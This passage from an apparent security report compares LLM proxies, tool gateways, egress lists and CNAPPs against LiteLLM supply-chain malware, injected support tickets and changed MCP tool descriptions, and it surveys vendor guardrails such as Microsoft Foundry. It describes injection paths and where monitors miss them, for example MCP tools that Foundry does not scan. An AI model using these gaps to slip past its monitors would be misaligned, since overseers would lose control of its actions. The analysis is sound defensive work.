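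Some scanners examine a new package's behaviour instead of waiting for an advisory. Socket published its October warning about two hours after the release. By then, PyPI had stopped distributing the package, but malicious container images remained available for another 39 minutes, so the warning could have helped teams that were about to start one.

Proof of origin would have worked against the March attack, because the attackers had bypassed the official pipeline, but LiteLLM began offering signed images only afterward. In October, the malicious software carried a genuine signature, so it would have passed such a check.

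Comparing the package with its public source code could have exposed the malware in both cases. Singh did this for the October release and found that a line added to a build file had brought in the malicious files. But he also found four harmless edits like those in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. An automatic comparison would have to allow for such edits, or it would raise an alarm at every release.

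An LLM proxy could not have detected either theft, even with a better injection detector. The malware read files and sent them directly to the attackers' server, and neither step involved traffic between an agent and its model. In October, the malware could also run on the proxy's machine, so the operator could not be sure the proxy's checks and logs were intact.

The proxy would also miss later use of the stolen keys, because an attacker who has a provider's key can contact the provider directly from another machine. Those requests never enter the proxy's logs, though the victim might notice them in the provider's usage records or bill. A tool gateway would miss both thefts because the malware made no tool calls.

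A kernel-level monitor could have recorded the October malware as it searched for SSH keys and read the environment variables of every process it could access. An LLM proxy has little reason to do either, so a rule against this behaviour should raise few false alarms on a dedicated server. The same rule would raise many more on a developer's laptop, where many legitimate programs read credential files. An alert that somebody reads an hour later can help people replace the keys sooner, but only a monitor that blocks the file access or the connection could have prevented the theft.

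**A list of permitted network destinations** looks particularly useful for an LLM proxy. A proxy needs to reach only a small set of model providers and internal services, and neither models.litellm.cloud nor litellm.dev would have been on the list. The firewall could have blocked the upload without detecting the malware. The October backdoor is a harder case because it read its server's address from a file on GitHub, which some operators would allow, but its connection to that server should still have failed.

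The same control could have helped in LiteLLM's build pipeline, where the poisoned scanner had to send the publishing credentials somewhere. But builds download software from many sites, so a strict list of allowed sites takes more work to maintain there. LiteLLM decided on a simpler measure, which is to run scans in a separate environment without the publishing credentials, so that a poisoned scanner can't steal them.

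Installing only releases that were at least a day old would also have prevented most exposure to both attacks, because PyPI and LiteLLM removed each malicious release within hours. Dholakia and Jaff planned a waiting period for LiteLLM's own dependencies after March. But the same rule delays security fixes, and attackers were already exploiting the MCP flaw on servers that hadn't upgraded. A team could exempt urgent fixes, but it would have to examine each one more carefully, since the October malware also arrived as an ordinary signed update.

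## How runtime checks compare with cloud-native application protection platforms

Anyone on the internet could reach the open LiteLLM proxies, a fault that a cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP) routinely checks for. But a conventional CNAPP doesn't receive the prompts and tool calls that pass through such a proxy. A company that already has a CNAPP therefore has good protection against dangers to its agents such as exposed proxies, but very little against those that appear only in prompts and tool calls.

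### What each part of a CNAPP reads

Tenable's *What is CNAPP?* lists 13 components. Tenable sells a CNAPP, but its list is typical. Five kinds of component matter most for an agent.

| Component | Data it reads | Example of what it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration checks (CSPM) | Settings of servers, databases and networks, from the cloud provider | An LLM proxy open to the internet |
| Permission analysis (CIEM) | Roles, access rights and records of their use | A support agent's account that can read every database |
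| Code and image scanning | Source code, deployment templates and container images | A library with a published flaw |
| Workload protection (CWPP) | Copies of disks, or a sensor's record of processes, files and connections | An unfamiliar program reading stored keys |
| Cloud detection and response (CDR) | The cloud provider's activity logs | An account that suddenly creates new credentials |

The platform has to calculate an account's rights, because they can come from several roles, and some roles allow the account to take on others. It can also compare those rights with recent activity. If a support agent's account is allowed to read every database in the company but has read only the ticket database for three months, the company can probably remove the other rights, which limits what an injected instruction can make the agent do.

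Workload protection can collect data with or without installing software on the server. *Redefining CNAPP*, a 2024 history of the market by Francis and Berthoty, describes the method that installs nothing, which helped make Wiz successful. The platform has the cloud provider copy a server's disk, attaches the copy to another machine and scans the files there. Security teams like this because they don't have to ask developers to install anything. But a disk copy doesn't record what a program did, and many containers run for only seconds, so a container can start and finish between two copies. An LLM agent that opens a new container for each task could do all its work without leaving anything for this method to find.

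The other method uses a sensor on the server, often a kernel-level monitor. (Vendors call this sensor an "agent", but it is unrelated to LLM agents.) Google Cloud's *Secure everything you build and run with Wiz* says that Wiz's sensor can block an attack in progress as well as detect it. Google owns Wiz and gives no detection rate, but the feature is common in CNAPPs. Francis and Berthoty, who each run a research business on security products, report that companies that once promoted scanning without sensors were all building sensors by 2024.

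A CNAPP and an LLM proxy can both monitor a running agent, but they receive different information about it. In the support-ticket theft, the CNAPP's sensor would record the harness connecting to the email service, and the cloud provider's log might record the agent's account reading customer data, but the agent does both every day. An LLM proxy would receive the ticket that prompted the email.

A CNAPP has the advantage of combining facts about the agent's surroundings. Wiz gives the example of a chatbot with a public address, a login that attackers can bypass, badly configured filters and tools that can read sensitive data. Each weakness may look minor on its own. Wiz records them in a graph, where a path from the internet through the chatbot to the data indicates that an attack is possible. The company running the chatbot can then close the path before anyone sends a hostile prompt. An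 LLM proxy can't find this path because it receives no information about network settings or cloud permissions.

### Eight threats and five controls

The entries below are inferences from the data each control receives, not test results. "Can" means a control has the information it needs, though its detector may still fail. The last column assumes a CNAPP with the five components above and no access to prompts.

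| Threat | Image scan | Pre-flight check | LLM proxy | Tool gateway | CNAPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable package | Can find it if a database lists the flaw | Can find it if a code scan covers libraries | No, because packages don't appear in model traffic | No, because packages don't appear in tool calls | Can find it, and can record whether the agent uses it |
| LLM proxy exposed to the internet | No, because exposure depends on where the image runs | Can find it if somebody tests from outside | Can log strangers' requests | No, because it handles only tool traffic | Can find it in the network settings |
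| Excessive permission | No, because the cloud account grants it | Can list what the agent's tools allow | Can block some uses with rules | Can block some uses with rules | Can find it by comparing rights with activity |
| Injected ticket | No, because it arrives later | Can estimate how often the agent obeys such text | Can flag the ticket or hold back the resulting call | Can flag the ticket if it arrives through the gateway | No, because it doesn't receive the text |
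| Secret in a response | Can find it only if the image contains it | Can find secrets in settings and code | Can redact it | Can redact it from a tool's result | Can find some stored secrets, but not the response |
| Harmful but permitted tool call | No, because it depends on the task | Can reveal a risky combination of tools | Can judge the call against the conversation | Can apply rules to the arguments | Can record the effect, which looks authorised |
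| Credential-stealing malware | Can find it after an advisory | Can find it by analysing the package's behaviour | No, because the theft bypasses model traffic | No, because the malware makes no tool calls | Can record or block the theft with a sensor |
| Changed tool description | No, if the tool server is remote | Can find it if somebody repeats the scan | Can flag it if the check reads tool definitions | Can compare it with the approved version | No, because it doesn't receive the description |

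The CNAPP does best against mistakes in the agent's environment and against malware. It does worst against the injected ticket, the secret in a response and the harmful but permitted call, which are the threats an LLM proxy has the most relevant information about.

Some of the entries need qualifying. A configuration check can show that an LLM proxy's port is open to the internet, but somebody has to try the default key to find out whether the proxy accepts it, as Wiz did in its survey. The check also covers only the cloud accounts the company has connected to its CNAPP, so it would miss a proxy an engineer set up in a personal account.

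A record of which packages run can shorten a long list of vulnerabilities. The analyst firm KuppingerCole reports that Sysdig's CNAPP uses such records to separate vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit now from dormant ones. This filtering works better for ordinary software than for agents. A web server that hasn't loaded a library for a month probably won't load it tomorrow, but an agent with a shell may run any program in its container as soon as it reads something that prompts it to.

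Products of the same kind also differ in what they check. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Security* describes a service that scans the descriptions of MCP tools as well as their inputs and outputs. API7 says that AISIX checks tool calls but not the request that fetches the list of tools, so its tool gateway would pass a poisoned description to the harness without checking it. A buyer who wants protection against changed descriptions has to ask whether a product scans them.

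### Vendors are combining the products

CNAPP vendors have begun to inspect prompts themselves. Aqua Security, which makes the Trivy scanner and sells a CNAPP, announced such a feature in 2025 in *From Prompt to Production*. The feature intercepts model traffic inside the customer's containers, so developers don't have to change the application. Aqua says the feature can detect prompt injection, but the announcement gives no error rates.

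In March 2026, Wiz launched an AI Application Protection Platform. Security Boulevard's *Wiz Launches AI-APP to Tackle ‘New Anatomy’ of Cyber Risk* (2026) describes it as a significant evolution of the cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP) market, and Wiz calls it the natural evolution of the CNAPP. The platform inventories a company's models, agents and tools, including ones that developers built themselves. It then monitors prompts, replies, and activity on the servers and in the cloud account.

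In its announcement, Wiz describes detecting a manipulated prompt rather than blocking it. The platform can also show which of a customer's AI services have Cloudflare's prompt filter in front of them and which remain exposed. This feature suggests that customers still need a separate filter alongside Wiz's platform.

Palo Alto Networks, another CNAPP vendor, has bought several of the missing parts. It acquired Portkey and released Portkey's gateway under its own name six weeks later, according to the company's *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026). The gateway sits between agents and the models and MCP tools they use, so it works as both an LLM proxy and a tool gateway.

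Palo Alto Networks has also added checks before deployment. Its *New Features* (2026) for July describes trial attacks that try to make an agent combine harmless tools into a harmful sequence, such as retrieving an access key and then emailing it to an outsider. They test for the kind of flaw that Zha and colleagues confirmed in real MCP servers. The August *New Features* describes a new scanner for skills and an inventory of agents, models and datasets drawn from Cortex Cloud, the company's cloud security platform. The company now sells some version of most controls in the threat table.

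Customers can also combine products from different vendors. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* explains how to set up a LiteLLM proxy to send prompts, replies and tool calls to Palo Alto's detection service. The CNAPP vendor's detector assesses the text, and the open-source proxy enforces the result. For some products, the customer no longer needs a proxy. If a company turns on the Prisma AIRS integration for Claude, Anthropic sends each user's prompt to Palo Alto's service before the model processes it. As of August, the integration covered only text and was available only in the US region.

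CrowdStrike, which also sells a CNAPP, announced on 3 November that it would buy two companies, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, says that Fiddler accounts for about four-fifths of the price. Fiddler's models filter prompts and replies at runtime, which the company says adds less than 80 milliseconds. Dreadnode runs simulated attacks and looks for flaws in MCP servers. CrowdStrike is also adding a switch that lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting.

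Agent Security Index, a directory that may earn money from sponsored listings, counted 102 agent security products on 20 November 2026. Larger companies owned 28 of them. For example, Check Point owns Lakera Guard, and SentinelOne owns Prompt Security. A larger owner doesn't guarantee that a product will continue, since the directory also lists LLM Guard among the 28, and the developers of that open-source scanner stopped maintaining it in July.

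### Checks inside Microsoft Foundry

A customer can't put an LLM proxy inside an agent loop that a cloud provider runs, but the provider can put its own checks there. Microsoft does this in Foundry, its service for building and running agents. Microsoft says Foundry can scan text at four points: the user's input, a proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are unfinished previews.

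Suppose a company runs its support agent in Foundry and wants to stop instructions hidden in tickets. A guardrail in Foundry is a named set of controls, and Microsoft explains how to create one:

1. The team opens the Guardrails page in the Foundry portal and creates a new guardrail, which starts with some default controls.
2. It adds a control for indirect attacks, with the tool's response as the place to scan and "annotate and block" as the action.
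3. It assigns the guardrail to a test copy of the agent, because the change takes effect immediately.
4. It asks the test agent to read a hostile ticket. If the control works, a message names the risk and the place where Foundry detected it.
5. It assigns the guardrail to the real agent.

From then on, when the agent fetches a ticket, a classifier scans the whole response before Foundry adds it to the agent's memory. Microsoft says the agent stops immediately if the classifier detects an attack. Stopping protects the customer list but leaves the ticket unanswered, even if the classifier was wrong. Each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, so checking both the call and the response would add 4 to 8 seconds over 40 tool calls.

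Microsoft promotes Foundry as having runtime controls "at every stage of agent execution", in the words of Microsoft's product page. The documentation describes several gaps:

- The checks on tools work only if the tool supports them. The list from April 2026 has eight tools, including SharePoint, Azure Functions and browser automation, but not MCP. For a tool that isn't on the list, the control has no effect.
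- An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its model. If the team forgets a control when it writes the agent's guardrail, the stricter setting on the model doesn't apply.
- The controls can block an agent or do nothing. Foundry can annotate a model's text without blocking it, but it doesn't offer this for agents, so a team can't first measure false alarms on an agent's real work.
- A company can also deploy an agent in its own container. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* says that such an agent runs without a guardrail unless the developer sets one, and describes screening only the prompts the agent receives and the responses it returns.

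The guardrail scans tickets that the support agent reads from SharePoint, but it may not scan the same tickets if the agent reads them through an MCP server. Even then, the portal would still list the control as part of the guardrail.

Microsoft's separate gateway for MCP tools is also in preview. Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* explains how to use it to limit how often an agent calls a tool and which network addresses may connect. None of the example policies scans the content of a call for injection. The gateway doesn't log individual tool traces or cover tools that a customer added before connecting the gateway. Microsoft tells customers to check that the address in the tool's settings is the gateway's, because otherwise the agent will still contact the MCP server directly.

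Foundry agents can also send security alerts to Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's CNAPP. *Extending Defender’s AI Threat Protection to Microsoft Foundry Agents* (danielavillarreal, 2026) announced a preview in February that covers tool misuse, abuse of permissions and attempts to change an agent's goal. These alerts appear alongside the security team's other cloud alerts, which makes it easier to connect a suspicious tool call with, say, a login from an unfamiliar address. The post doesn't report how many attacks the system misses.

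In Copilot Studio, another Microsoft service for building agents, Defender can block actions as well as report them. Microsoft (2026) treats an agent's ability to call tools as equivalent to the ability to run code. Before each tool call, Copilot Studio sends Defender the call's inputs, the results of earlier steps and information about the user, and Microsoft says Defender then allows or blocks the call. Customers can use another company's monitor instead, but it must respond within one second. In Matsuzaki's tests, each of AI Guard's assessments took at least 1.5 seconds, which would have been too slow.

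Microsoft covers coding agents in a third way. According to Microsoft, Defender connects to the harness of Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI on the user's own machine and scans prompts, tool calls and tool responses. This feature is in preview and does have an audit mode, which records detections but lets the action continue. Microsoft recommends starting with that mode.

The protection a customer gets therefore depends on which Microsoft service runs the agent. Microsoft has also published an open specification that might make such checks more uniform, but only if harness makers adopt it. The specification defines eight points where a harness can consult a policy, including before and after each model call, and covers failing closed when a check itself breaks down.

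### Whether a CNAPP is enough

ARMO, which sells runtime monitoring for cloud software, argues that CNAPPs can't protect agents no matter how many policies a customer adds. In *Why Legacy Security Tools Fail to Protect Cloud AI Workloads*, Hirschberg (2026), ARMO's chief technology officer, calls CNAPPs "architecturally blind to AI runtime behavior". The article includes a table in which ARMO rates its own product against a "typical" CNAPP, but it reports no tests to support the ratings.

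Hirschberg's argument depends on treating a CNAPP as a set of configuration checks and scans. Many CNAPPs also have runtime sensors. Before his article appeared in March 2026, Aqua and Microsoft had announced features that inspect prompts or monitor tool calls. The gap is therefore not inherent to CNAPPs. Hirschberg is right about a CNAPP without such features, which may record that an agent called an administrative service but can't determine whether a user or a hostile document prompted the call.

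One of his examples also shows how useful the older checks can be. An injected prompt makes an assistant call an administrative tool through an account with too many permissions, and customer data leaves through a permitted address. The company's configuration checks in this example had reported the excessive permissions three months earlier, but nobody had fixed them. Removing those permissions could have prevented or reduced the theft even if the injected prompt had gone unrecognised.

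ARMO's sensor records what an agent normally does, and the customer can then block anything else. But Hirschberg also argues that agents have no stable pattern of behaviour, because they may legitimately call one service on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. Recording normal behaviour could work well for an agent that only summarises tickets. For a coding agent, the customer would have to choose between many false alarms and a very broad definition of normal.

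KuppingerCole takes nearly the opposite view. In its 2026 market report, it says CNAPPs are becoming the "operational foundation" for securing AI applications, and it expects them to cover prompts and autonomous workflows as well as cloud settings. KuppingerCole describes its research as vendor-neutral, though its clients include software makers. The acquisitions and new features support its view of where the market is heading, but they don't show that the combined products stop attacks on agents.

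KuppingerCole's profile of Sysdig, one of the vendors it recommends considering, describes partial coverage. Sysdig's CNAPP checks that only permitted users can reach AI services and has runtime detections for coding agents, but it doesn't check that a company develops and deploys its models securely. The profile lists features without giving detection rates, and KuppingerCole tells buyers to run a trial before choosing a product.

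The third position, that a company needs both kinds of product, has the best support. Hirschberg himself concludes that ARMO's product complements CNAPPs rather than replacing them. This conclusion suits companies that want to sell an additional product, but it also follows from the data each control receives. An LLM proxy can't find an excessive cloud permission, and a CNAPP can't find instructions injected through a ticket unless it has access to prompts. A company doesn't necessarily have to buy from two vendors, since one product may now include both kinds of check. It still has to confirm that the prompt checks cover its own agents and tools, because the Foundry documentation shows that they may not.

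Nobody appears to have published an independent test that runs the same attacks against a CNAPP and an LLM proxy. Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS* says the directory is preparing laboratory tests but has no results yet for any product it lists. In 2024, before agents became common, Francis and Berthoty wrote that comparative testing of CNAPP sensors was almost unheard of, partly because a tester first has to build a realistic cloud system to run them on. A test with agents would also need realistic tools and tickets, and enough harmless work to measure false alarms.
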